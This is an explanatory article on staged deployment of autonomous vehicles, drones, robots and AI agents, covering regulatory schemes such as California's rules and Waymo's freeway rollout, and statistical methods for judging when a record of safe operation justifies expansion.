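# Staged integration of AI agents and autonomous machines: from restricted domains to shared human spaces

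## Why autonomous systems are confined before they enter shared spaces

Staged integration means starting an autonomous machine or program under tight limits and loosening them in steps until it works among people who have no part in running it. Regulators and companies use this approach for drones, driverless taxis, delivery and cleaning robots, and AI agents. AI agents are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

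Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, limited public rides in its driverless taxis to urban and suburban roads until November 2025, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025). Employees and their guests first rode on freeways for more than a year. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) then announced freeway trips for some of the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, with more riders and cities to follow. A year later, California barred the driverless cars from its freeways after several drove into a construction zone, and Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The company continued testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

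### The working parts of a staged scheme

Two terms apply to drones and software as well as to cars. A *restricted domain* is the set of places, conditions, users or resources to which an operator or regulator confines a system. A *shared space* is a setting where the system meets people who did not agree to take part and whom its operator does not control. The two can overlap. A robotaxi that may only drive in a few mapped districts is in a restricted domain, but it still drives among strangers. When Waymo limited its freeway rides to employees, the cars still shared the road with the public.

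An *expansion* is any step that lets a system operate in more places or conditions, serve more users, run in greater numbers or exercise more powers. The *expansion test* is the evidence and decision required before an expansion. An *exposure cap* limits how much the system may operate at a given stage, measured in miles, vehicles, users or money. *Withdrawal* returns the system to an earlier, narrower stage, as happened to Waymo in November 2026.

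California, which overhauled its rules for driverless cars in April 2026, confines self-driving to a vehicle's *operational design domain* (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed it. Under *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, a manufacturer must certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside that domain. The article also requires new approval for changes such as a new area, type of road or vehicle model, different hours, or an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed.

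Before an ordinary car's operating domain can expand, its maker must drive a further 25,000 test miles and submit an updated safety case. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The department then decides whether to allow the expansion. It can also cap the daily fleet size, shorten operating hours or require a safety driver, and it can do so immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. The department can therefore shrink the domain before investigating, although a company must provide evidence before expanding it. To have the restrictions lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has dealt with the fault.

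Other staged schemes have the same parts, though some leave one or two of them unwritten. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, describes a "phased, incremental approach" to drones in *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. According to *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026), one of the agency's current programmes will examine flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders, each of which would be an expansion by place. For a software agent, the restricted domain may be a single folder or a test account, the cap may be a spending limit, and withdrawal may mean cancelling a password. The expansion test is the part most often left unwritten. A firm that gives its agent wider access because customers asked for it is using demand as its test, which is a poor one.

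### Ways to restrict a domain

Operators and regulators have six main ways to restrict a system, and they usually combine several. The table gives a typical example of each.

| Restriction by | Drones | Road vehicles | Robots | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | A corridor kept clear of other aircraft | A mapped service area | A fenced cell in a factory | A test copy of a company's database |
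| Conditions | Flight only within the pilot's sight | No driving in dense fog | Work only when a hall is quiet | Only tasks on an agreed list |
| Users | Licensed pilots | Employees and their guests | Trained staff | Invited testers |
| Numbers | One aircraft per pilot | A daily fleet limit | One machine per floor | A spending limit |
| Powers | Carrying a camera but no cargo | Driving only with a person ready to take over | Capped speed and force | Reading files without changing them |
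| Law | A waiver for one operator | A permit to test without charging fares | Ethics approval for a public trial | A place in a regulatory sandbox |

Limits on place are the simplest to enforce, because a *geofence*, a boundary on a map that software prevents a machine from crossing, depends only on reliable position data. Limits on conditions are harder to enforce. A car confined to clear weather must detect when the weather worsens and respond safely, so California asks manufacturers to explain how their cars will do both.

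Restricting who may use a machine ensures that the people relying on it know what it is, but does little to protect bystanders. Limiting the number of machines reduces the total harm a hidden fault can do before someone finds it, though each machine remains as dangerous as before.

Limiting what a system can do matters most for software agents, because an agent with the right password can reach a bank account as easily as a calendar. Developers often set these limits through a *permission mode*, a setting that determines which actions the agent may take alone and which need a person's approval.

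Unlike other restrictions, legal ones are enforced through penalties and need not be built into the machine. American drone pilots, for instance, must generally keep their aircraft in view unless the FAA grants an exception. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a general rule for flight beyond the visual line of sight (BVLOS) was still under federal review in early December 2026. In a *regulatory sandbox*, by contrast, a regulator lets selected firms test under supervision, often with some rules relaxed.

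### What changes when strangers are present

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) contrasts two extremes of autonomous vehicle. At one extreme are self-moving cranes in factories, heavy trucks in open mines and driverless metro trains, which are few in number and do a well-understood job in a protected setting. At the other is a car sold to millions of people that can drive on any public road. The crane may have to meet safety requirements as strict as the car's, for example if it works in a chemical plant, but it is still far easier to assess, in large part because of who is around it.

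One reason to confine autonomous systems before they enter shared spaces is consent. Somebody who books a driverless taxi can find out about the risk and decline the ride. Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mutual Benefit* that no company can get the same agreement from every cyclist and pedestrian its cars will pass. They argue that road testing raises the same ethical issues as research on human subjects, and they judge it by the principles of the Belmont Report, which underlies American rules for such research. Testing is hard to reconcile with the principle of justice, because the people near the car bear the risk while the company gets most of the knowledge.

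In emergency medicine, researchers cannot ask an unconscious patient for consent, so an ethics board may approve a study on condition that the researchers consult the community beforehand and publish the results. Drawing on this practice, Goedicke and colleagues think approval by a public authority could serve the same purpose for self-driving cars, provided the companies share enough data for the authority to know what it is approving.

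It is debatable how well current approvals do that job. California requires manufacturers to tell local authorities which roads they will use, at what hours and from what date, but it gives those authorities no veto. In 2026 San Diego's transit agency objected that cities should have a say in whether robotaxis operate there. Staff at the state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger service, set the objection aside in the *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). They held that local control was outside their review of one company's expansion and belonged in the commission's general rulemaking, where cities can still argue for it.

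Consent is less of a concern when a machine can do little damage. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes a deployment of two trash-barrel robots in New York City plazas. The researchers sought consent afterwards from people who had engaged with the robots in recorded interactions, but did not ask passers-by. They had judged the risk minimal, which is much easier to accept for a trash barrel on wheels than for a car at freeway speed.

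People also react to a machine, and the machine must then handle their reactions. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, filmed two kinds of cleaning robot at work in a large European airport and found them technically proficient but socially clumsy. When a robot stops abruptly and a nearby passenger stops too, it is unclear which is giving way. Factory staff learn how the machine they work beside behaves, but a traveller meets the robot once and has only ordinary expectations about how things move.

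Bystanders often help robots that run into difficulty. Among the earlier studies that Brown and colleagues review, several describe people clearing a path for delivery robots, and one describes passers-by in Tallinn helping robots stuck in snow. This makes a record of smooth operation harder to interpret, because it partly reflects help that may not be available where people are in more of a hurry or the novelty has worn off.

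Shared spaces are also less predictable than restricted ones. A mine manager can more or less list what the trucks will meet, but nobody can do that for a street. Goedicke and colleagues cite the Google test car that came upon a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom, which no plausible simulation would have contained. That scene will probably never recur, but a car that drives long enough will keep meeting others that its designers did not think of. A software agent faces a similar problem when it leaves a test environment for the open web, where pages change without notice and strangers can plant text to mislead it.

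Harm is also harder to contain in shared spaces. A mine manager can stop every truck and clear the pit, but on a city street a stopped vehicle may itself cause problems. The San Diego agency feared, among other things, that stalled robotaxis would block its buses and trolleys. California's new rules restore a little control by giving companies two minutes to direct their fleets to leave or avoid an area once an emergency official marks it off. Stopping a software agent may not contain the harm, because an email it sent has already gone and a payment may be difficult to recover. And where every machine in a fleet runs the same program, a fault in one is probably present in all of them.

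### Evidence that only use can supply

If awkward reactions, rare situations and knock-on effects occur mainly in shared spaces, most of the evidence that a system can handle them must also come from there, though simulators and closed tracks supply some. But Brown and colleagues observe that most research on how robots should move among people takes place in simulations and laboratories, and their airport footage shows that familiar problems persist outside those settings.

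Safety is hardest to demonstrate through testing where the requirement is strictest. Serious crashes are rare per mile even with human drivers, so a driverless car could complete any affordable test programme without a serious crash and still fall well short of the required standard. Bishop and colleagues describe the same problem in civil aviation, where Western regulators accept evidence that engineers followed high-quality practices instead of requiring statistical proof that flight software is free of dangerous design faults. Such evidence is less reassuring for driverless cars because their key functions depend on machine learning, which undermines the established methods of checking software against its requirements.

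The remaining option is to start small. In what Bishop and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping," limited confidence justifies limited operation, and if nothing goes wrong, confidence grows and justifies more. Before Waymo's first driverless tests in California, its executives announced much the same plan in a blog post quoted by Automotive Fleet, saying they would begin in a limited territory and expand it as they gained confidence and experience.

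In practice, developers often relax one restriction while keeping another. California asks manufacturers for test miles on public roads throughout the domain they hope to enter, so a car has to drive there before it is approved for normal service. A safety driver can make that risk tolerable. Waymo took a similar approach when it carried employees on freeways, combining new roads with a familiar set of riders.

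Past operation predicts future operation only while the system keeps meeting the same mix of situations. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer of driving to predict how a system will drive in winter. Putting more cars on the same streets leaves the mix roughly unchanged, but moving them to freeways changes it, as do many other important expansions. Software updates cause a related problem, because the version on the road is no longer quite the one with the good record.

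Regulators would never approve an expansion if they required full proof of safety first, but requiring no evidence would expose bystanders to undiscovered faults. Every actual scheme requires something in between, and the hard part is deciding how much. What evidence is enough to justify a given expansion, and who should judge it? Did the evidence that companies and regulators relied on for past expansions hold up?

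## How much safe operation justifies the next expansion

A perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks. By the *rule of three*, if nothing has gone wrong in n independent trials, the chance of failure on each trial is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A system that fails with probability p per trial gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

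Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no deaths from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 such operations without a death can rule out only death rates above 3%.

The "95%" means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean that the system is 95% likely to be better than the bound. That probability would depend on how likely the system was to be good before the trials began.

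### Matching the average driver

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American road traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile counts as a trial, dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A developer's cars would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate per mile is no higher than the average driver's. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

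Even this figure is a minimum, because it applies only if nobody dies. A car exactly as safe as the average driver would kill three people, on average, over 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. A car ten times safer would have about a 75% chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far cars that do cause some deaths must drive to show that they are safer than human drivers.

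| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with none, to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

All these distances are for 95% confidence, and those in the last column also give the developer an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The required distance rises steeply as the improvement shrinks. To show a death rate 5% lower than that of human drivers, the cars would have to drive 215 billion miles. A company can learn a good deal about crashes from a fleet of realistic size, but to learn about deaths it must either wait a very long time or assume that fewer crashes mean fewer deaths.

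The same arithmetic applies to a single expansion. If a car drives California's 25,000 extra test miles without a crash, the rule of three puts its crash rate below 12,000 per 100 million miles, but that limit is more than sixty times the human rate in the table. So few miles can reveal that a car handles the new roads badly, but they can't show that it is as safe as a human driver. The decision to expand therefore depends almost entirely on the safety case that the company submits with the mileage.

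Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety". They wanted simulation, scenario tests and other methods to supplement road miles, but expected some uncertainty to remain. They suggested that pilot studies might therefore be an essential step before widespread use, under regulations designed to change as evidence comes in. This approach is similar to staged integration, but it does not specify how large a pilot the evidence can support at any given point.

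### Counting what is known beforehand

The rule of three ignores everything known about a system before its trials. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much this can matter. Suppose a dye used in medical scans causes a serious reaction in 15 out of 10,000 patients, and doctors then give a new dye to 167 patients without any reaction. By the rule of three, the new dye's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old one, even though nobody had any reason to think it was that dangerous.

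Bayesian statistics can use the earlier knowledge. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a distribution of belief over the possible risks, and updates it on the results. Winkler and colleagues used a prior centred on the old dye's risk, with 95% of the belief below five times that risk. After 167 good results, this 95% bound fell to 0.11%.

However, the answer now depends on the prior. Winkler and colleagues found that even the priors statisticians usually call "noninformative" give very different results when there are no failures to count. In the dye example, the bounds range from nearly zero to 1.8%.

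An assessor would have to guess to give a full prior distribution for the safety of a new self-driving car. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only the few beliefs the assessor can defend. It then uses the prior that fits those beliefs and leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

Applied to the RAND problem, the method of Zhao and colleagues starts with an assessor's confidence before any road testing. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than the average driver. The most pessimistic assumption puts the other 10% of belief on a death rate just above the human one, because a car with that rate is unacceptable but takes the longest to detect. The prior odds are then nine to one in favour of the safer car, and 95% confidence requires nineteen to one. A record without deaths must therefore roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles, a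 quarter of the RAND figure. If the assessor starts only 10% confident, the same calculation gives about 480 million miles, well over the RAND figure.

Winkler and colleagues distrust worst-case numbers because they can cause harm. In one of their examples, a newborn girl was the first to test positive in a screening programme for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. A "cautious" upper bound on the false positive rate put her chance of being ill at less than 2%, whereas a candid estimate gave about 5%, so the cautious bound understated the risk to her. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem by using a pessimistic value for the final quantity, the one on which somebody will act, and setting everything else to fit. The result can still be more pessimistic than necessary.

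### Forecasting the next period

Sixty-nine million miles is still far more than most developers can drive before they carry passengers. Therefore, in their work on confidence bootstrapping, Bishop and colleagues asked how likely a fleet is to get through the next year without a mishap. A regulator deciding on next year's fleet needs that probability rather than the car's death rate to eight decimal places.

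The calculation needs three quantities. P is the probability, judged before operation begins, that the system has no dangerous design fault and so will never itself cause a mishap. The ratio r is the amount of planned future operation divided by the amount of past operation, so if the cars have driven 1 million miles and the plan is for 5 million more, r is 5. The third quantity, x, is the chance that a faulty system would have completed the past operation without a mishap.

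A clean past can come about in two ways. Either the system is sound, with probability P, or it is faulty and got lucky, with probability (1 − P)x. For the future to be clean as well, a faulty system has to stay lucky for 1 + r periods of the same length, which happens with probability x^(1+r). Dividing the chance of a clean past and future by the chance of a clean past gives the probability of no future mishap:

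(P + (1 − P)x^(1+r)) / (P + (1 − P)x)

Nobody knows x, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest probability of no mishap. With P = 0.9 and r = 5, an x of 0.1 gives a probability of 0.99, because a fault that severe would almost certainly have shown itself already. An x of 0.9 gives 0.96, because the fault is mild enough that it may stay hidden for some time yet. The lowest probability is 0.94, near x = 0.69.

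In that worst case, the clean record has lowered the probability of a fault from 10% to about 7%. A fault with x = 0.69 would strike, on average, about once every 2.7 periods as long as the past one, so it would have an 84% chance of striking at least once in the next five. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 6% risk. The risk is highest for such a fault because it is rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon.

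This assumes that a faulty system has one particular fault rate, whereas an assessor might spread belief over many. The worst prior still has a single fault rate, so searching over x is enough to find it. With many possible fault rates, x and x^(1+r) in the formula become averages over all of them. Because the curve of x^(1+r) bends upward, the average of x^(1+r) is at least as high as its value at the average x, by Jensen's inequality. Replacing the spread with a single fault rate whose x equals that average therefore leaves the denominator unchanged and cannot raise the numerator, so the forecast cannot improve.

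The worst-case probability of no mishap never falls below P, however far ahead one looks, because a sound system stays sound. If P is zero, the guarantee is also zero, whatever the mileage. In this method, a clean record can only strengthen confidence that already existed.

### The confidence horizon of a growing fleet

An operator can also use the formula in reverse to find the *confidence horizon*, which is how much further operation its past safe operation supports at a chosen level of confidence. Bishop and colleagues write this horizon as k times the past operation and tabulate the P that each k requires. For a fleet that grows steadily, the second column below gives the same horizon in calendar time, as a multiple of the time since growth began.

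| Horizon as a multiple of past operation (k) | Multiple of past time, growing fleet | P for 90% confidence | P for 95% confidence | P for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 2.32 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 9.05 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

An operator that wants 95% confidence over a future period five times as long as its past operation must start with P at 0.92. If the period is one fifth as long as its past operation, P can start at 0.50. For the long periods toward the bottom of the table, the required P is nearly as high as the confidence sought, so the clean record adds almost nothing and the operator is relying on what it believed at the start.

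With a fleet of constant size, total operation grows in proportion to calendar time. If k is 5, two clean months support the remaining ten months of a year-long pilot. A growing fleet reaches the end of its horizon sooner. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, the number of cars on the road is proportional to the time since production began, and the total distance driven is proportional to the square of that time. The horizon ends when the total distance reaches k + 1 times its present value. If production has been running for time t, this happens at time t√(k + 1), which leaves (√(k + 1) − 1)t. For k = 5 this is 1.45t, so a year of clean driving supports about another year and a half, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size. The result is the same for any steady rate of production.

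A jump in production shortens the horizon at once. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, a company with k = 5 quadruples its output after five years, and the horizon drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 and doesn't recover until about year 8. In another, the operator of a simple industrial vehicle runs five of them for two years and then adds ten a month, which leaves a horizon of about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year, and ten after that, keeps the horizon above fifteen months. A regulator could likewise use an exposure cap to set the pace of growth so that there is always time to react before the evidence runs out.

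The calculation for road cars is more modest. Bishop and colleagues imagine a developer that is 80% confident, from simulation and closed tracks, that its car's accident rate is no higher than one per 100 million kilometres, close to the human average. It wants 90% confidence of no mishap during the test phase, so k is 3, meaning that each clean car-month supports three more. Each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month. The developer runs one car in the first month and three in the second. It then has four clean car-months, which support twelve more, so it runs nine cars in the third month. If it stops adding cars there, its thirteen clean car-months support another thirty-nine, enough to run the nine cars for 4.3 months.

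The distances are tiny compared with RAND's, even though the tripling looks fast. Thirty-nine car-months come to only 390,000 kilometres, and 90% confidence is a loose standard over so short a distance. A car that just met the target of one accident per 100 million kilometres would have about a 0.4% chance of an accident over that distance. The developer has accepted a risk of up to 10%, about twenty-five times as much. The 10% is an upper limit rather than a forecast, but the developer has agreed to act on it.

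The first car-month has no operating record before it, so its worst-case guarantee is P. In this example P is 80%, which is below the 90% the developer asked for. Something else has to justify that month, such as a safety driver.

### Where the initial confidence comes from

The reasoning so far depends on P, which Bishop and colleagues acknowledge is hard to establish. They think a substantial probability of having no dangerous fault is plausible for a simple machine in a protected place, such as a mine truck with a separate safety monitor that brakes for obstacles. They would not claim it for a car sold to the public. Traffic produces dangers that a simple monitor cannot recognise, and a car that braked whenever it was unsure would stop too often to be useful.

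For such cars they weaken the requirement, so that P becomes the probability that the fault rate is below some very small bound, as in the example of the nine test cars. This works as long as the bound adds little risk over the period in question, which is about the first hundred car-months in that example. Beyond that, the method is too pessimistic because it assumes a good car's fault rate equals the bound, however many miles it drives without incident. The developer therefore needs new evidence from simulation or verification to lower the bound as the fleet grows.

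Engineers have also been confident and wrong. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) calculates how such doubt affects the risk of a newly approved system. Suppose its makers claim that it fails once in a billion uses, and there is a 99% chance that they are right. If they are wrong, it might fail as often as once in a thousand uses. The worst-case risk on the next use is then about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed rate. Almost all of that risk comes from the 1% chance that the claim is mistaken, so claiming an even lower failure rate would barely reduce it.

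They suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims turned out wrong, and by how much. Zhao and colleagues propose something similar, starting from the fraction of comparable systems, checked in comparable ways, that proved free of safety faults after long use. This seems the right evidence to use, though few systems similar to driverless cars have a long enough history. Until somebody collects such data, P is an expert's judgement, and a company that wants to expand has a strong incentive to judge generously.

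If P is the probability that the system has no dangerous fault, a single mishap caused by the system proves that it has a fault, and no guarantee remains. Bishop and colleagues defend this result for early operation. A car that should have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, but has one within the first 100,000, should not be presumed safe.

The reaction makes less sense later on, because even a good car eventually has an accident. A car that meets a target of one accident in 100 million miles has about a 10% chance of having had one by 10 million miles, and an even chance by 70 million. A car ten times worse has better than a one in three chance of reaching 10 million miles without any. Over this range, either a single accident or a clean record can be due to luck. Far beyond 100 million miles, there are enough accidents to use ordinary statistics. The 2022 method does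 not cover the mileage in between. Zhao and colleagues' method can handle a few failures, but it puts a bound on the failure rate and does not forecast the next period. The gap is awkward for regulators because a successful company will want to expand fastest at these mileages.

The forecast also assumes that the software and its surroundings stay the same, which few expansions allow.

### Koopman's objection

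Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, rejects the approach. In *SCSC Talk* (2022), a lecture abstract, he argued that bootstrapping on test exposure puts other road users at undue risk, and that assuming the system is "probably perfect" does not solve the problem. The lecture's outline, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), also lists phased deployment among the schemes that will not work as their users hope, and concludes that "safety testing" without a driver is itself unsafe. A company that has to remove the safety driver to find out whether its car is safe exposes people on the street to a risk that nobody has yet measured.

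Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, explain why a clean test record is likely to mislead. They imagine a developer that collects 100 million miles of road data, uses them in simulations, and then checks the results with 10 million miles of road tests. Many situations that arise only once in 100 million miles will be missing from the data, and together they may be common. If there are twenty such situations, each fatal if the car has not been prepared for it, about seven will be missing from the data. Together, those seven will occur about once every 14 million miles. The car would then have a roughly even chance of completing its 10 million test miles without a death, even though it would kill people several times as often as human drivers do.

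By 2023, robotaxi companies were citing their driving records in San Francisco as evidence of safety. Koopman (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, argued that it was too early to declare victory, because each company had driven about 5 million miles and proving safety would take more than 100 million. Waymo has driven much farther since then.

Koopman would build on the safety case, the structured argument that California now also requires. In an example from Koopman's 2021 slides, the claim that a car avoids pedestrians rests on the argument that it detects them and steers around them, or stops if it cannot. Each of those smaller claims needs its own evidence from tests, analysis or simulation. Once the car is on the road, *safety performance indicators* show whether the claims still hold. If the car starts detecting pedestrians later than the argument assumes, the claim has failed,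 even if the car has not hit anyone.

Koopman and Wagner accept that some uncertainty will remain when the first cars enter service. They ask for as much testing as is practicable, rigorous engineering and a strong safety culture, followed by close monitoring that treats near misses as seriously as crashes. Near misses usually far outnumber crashes, so a company that investigates each one can discover many problems before they injure someone. They support small pilots only once the developer has good reason to expect the car to be safe at that scale, and they do not accept a plan to fix faults later as such a reason.

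The 2022 paper thanks Koopman for comments on earlier versions and agrees with him about mileage alone, since its formula guarantees nothing when P is zero. Strigini's 2021 slides, *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, advised developers to start with strong arguments made in advance and to guard against the possibility that those arguments are wrong. A good safety case is the natural source of such arguments, so the two approaches partly fit together, with the safety case supporting P and the formula limiting how far a company may rely on it.

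The charge against "probably perfect" arguments is harder to answer, because in their simplest form P is the probability that the system is perfect. Bishop and colleagues can reply that they don't recommend that form for cars on public roads, but their weaker version still needs a figure for the developer's confidence, and they leave open how much confidence the evidence should create. Strigini argues that bootstrapping lets decision-makers limit the risk to the public, while the vendor still bears the consequences of being badly wrong. Bootstrapping does limit the risk, but only to whatever level the decision-maker finds acceptable, which in the example of the nine test cars was about twenty-five times the human rate. Koopman's complaint about undue risk still applies at that level, and a stricter standard, such as 99% confidence, would require a P that few developers could defend.

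The approaches also differ in what should stop an expansion. In the 2022 examples, a fleet grows until it has a mishap, whereas Koopman would stop the growth when a claim in the safety case fails, which should usually happen sooner. Under Bishop and colleagues' method, an assessor can also stop earlier by counting any breach of a car's safety limits as a mishap. But a car is much less likely to avoid every breach than to avoid every crash, so P falls, and a single breach voids the guarantee. For a fleet that will certainly have near misses, Koopman's approach is more workable because it includes a way to proceed after a failure: the company finds the broken claim, repairs it and gathers new evidence.

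However, it does not give regulators a numerical threshold, so someone still has to decide how safe is safe enough. California asks for a safety case showing that the car poses no unreasonable risk. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) considers that bar too low, because in the car industry "no unreasonable risk" means only that a vehicle is not dangerous enough to be recalled.

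## When evidence from a restricted domain holds outside it

Whatever standard of safety a regulator sets, the record that a company submits comes from the old domain, while the decision concerns the new one. The two differ mainly in their *operating profile*, meaning how often the system meets each kind of situation. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets out the standard formula from software engineering, in which the overall risk is a sum over kinds of situation. For a car it reads:

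failures per mile = (encounters per mile with situation 1 × chance of failing in it) + (the same for situation 2) + …

An expansion changes the first factor in each term. The second can stay exactly as it was, and the total can still jump.

### A hypothetical car and its closed lanes

If a car has driven ten million miles without a failure, the rule of three puts its overall failure rate below 0.3 per million miles with 95% confidence. But suppose it met only ten closed lanes in that distance. A car that fails at a fraction f of closed lanes gets through ten with probability (1 − f)^10, which equals 0.05 when f is 26%. The record is therefore compatible with a car that fails at one closed lane in four.

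On the old streets this hardly matters, because the car meets a closed lane only once per million miles, and a 26% failure rate would mean only 0.26 failures over that distance. If the company moves the car to roads with a closed lane every 10,000 miles, the car will meet a hundred of them per million miles, and the same bound allows up to 26 failures. That is almost ninety times the rate that ten million miles without a failure seemed to rule out. The true rate may be far lower, but the old record doesn't show that it is.

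Even ten may be too high a count, because a car that passed the same roadworks on ten mornings has really dealt with only one closed lane. Zhao notes that neighbouring miles share routes, weather and traffic, and that 2,000 tests linked in these ways can carry much less information than 2,000 independent ones. "Closed lane" is also a broad category, covering both cones in daylight and a worker waving a torch at night. A single category can hide large differences in performance. In one experiment that Zhao cites, changing the format of a prompt without changing its meaning moved a language model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

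The profile can shift while the operational design domain (ODD) stays the same, because the ODD lists permitted conditions but not how often each occurs. Users alone can cause a shift. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, estimate very roughly that it had completed 50,000 treatments before the first overdose. One of the faults responsible appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators could type that fast only with practice.

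For software agents, the profile is the mix of tasks that people give them. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's reliability only for a stated profile. In its experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. At those rates, a user who asked 90% easier questions and 10% harder ones would get correct answers about 87% of the time. With the proportions reversed, the figure would be about 59%. When a company tests an agent on its own staff and then releases it to the public, the mix may shift in the same way, from mostly easier tasks to mostly harder ones.

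### Carrying a record to a new version or a new city

At each new stage, companies usually argue that the new version or the new city is no worse than the old one, so the old record should count. Some regulators already accept such arguments. American medical device rules let a maker show that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to its predecessor.

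Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much assurance an assessor gains from believing that a new system is no less reliable than the one it replaces. In their simplest case, the assessor knows that the old system fails with probability p per use, and has confidence c that the new one is no worse. Before any testing of the new system, its expected failure probability could be as high as 1 − (1 − p)c. If p is 1 in 10,000 and c is 99%, that is about 1 in 100, or 100 times the old system's. Nearly all of this comes from the 1% of doubt, because nothing rules out the new system failing on every use if the belief is wrong.

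Testing the new version reduces that doubt, but assessors can easily combine the old and new evidence wrongly. Bishop and colleagues suggest that if an upgrade demonstrably does no harm, an assessor can treat the old version's record as the new one's and err only towards pessimism. This is true at the time of the switch, but Littlewood and colleagues show that an assessor who uses beliefs about the old version as the prior for the new one becomes too optimistic once the new version has passed tests of its own, even if the new version is certainly better.

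A toy example shows why. Suppose an old program is equally likely to be flawless or to fail every time. If an assessor carries that belief over to the new version, a single success will convince them that it is flawless. But suppose that if the old program always failed, the new version improves on it by failing only half the time. Then a success still leaves a one in three chance that the new version is a bad one, because the improvement can let it pass a test that the old program would have failed.

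Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to cover this problem for both new cities and new versions. They returned to the assessor who needed 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that a car was at least as safe as the average driver. If that assessor is certain that a second city is no worse, the car needs no further miles there. It needs 19 million more at 99% certainty and 170 million more at 80%.

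The last figure looks absurdly high next to the 69 million for the first city. It is so high because the assessor began with a strong belief about the car's safety in the first city but has only an indirect comparison for the second. Zhao and colleagues advise against discarding the old evidence, but see some use in comparing the result with a fresh assessment. A company should therefore gather direct reasons for confidence in the new city, because relying on a bare claim of similarity greatly increases the driving it needs to do.

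More recently, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates roughly how much evidence from one context counts in another. It considers a car that has driven in one city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and wants to show that it fails in at most one in 1,000 in summer.

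After 200 clean summer scenarios, the guaranteed confidence is 84%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 90%, as would about 120 more summer scenarios, and further winter driving adds less and less. The exact rate depends on the example's invented inputs. More importantly, this car is moving from a harder season to an easier one, whereas most expansions go from easy streets to difficult ones, where an assessor can rarely claim that the new domain is no worse.

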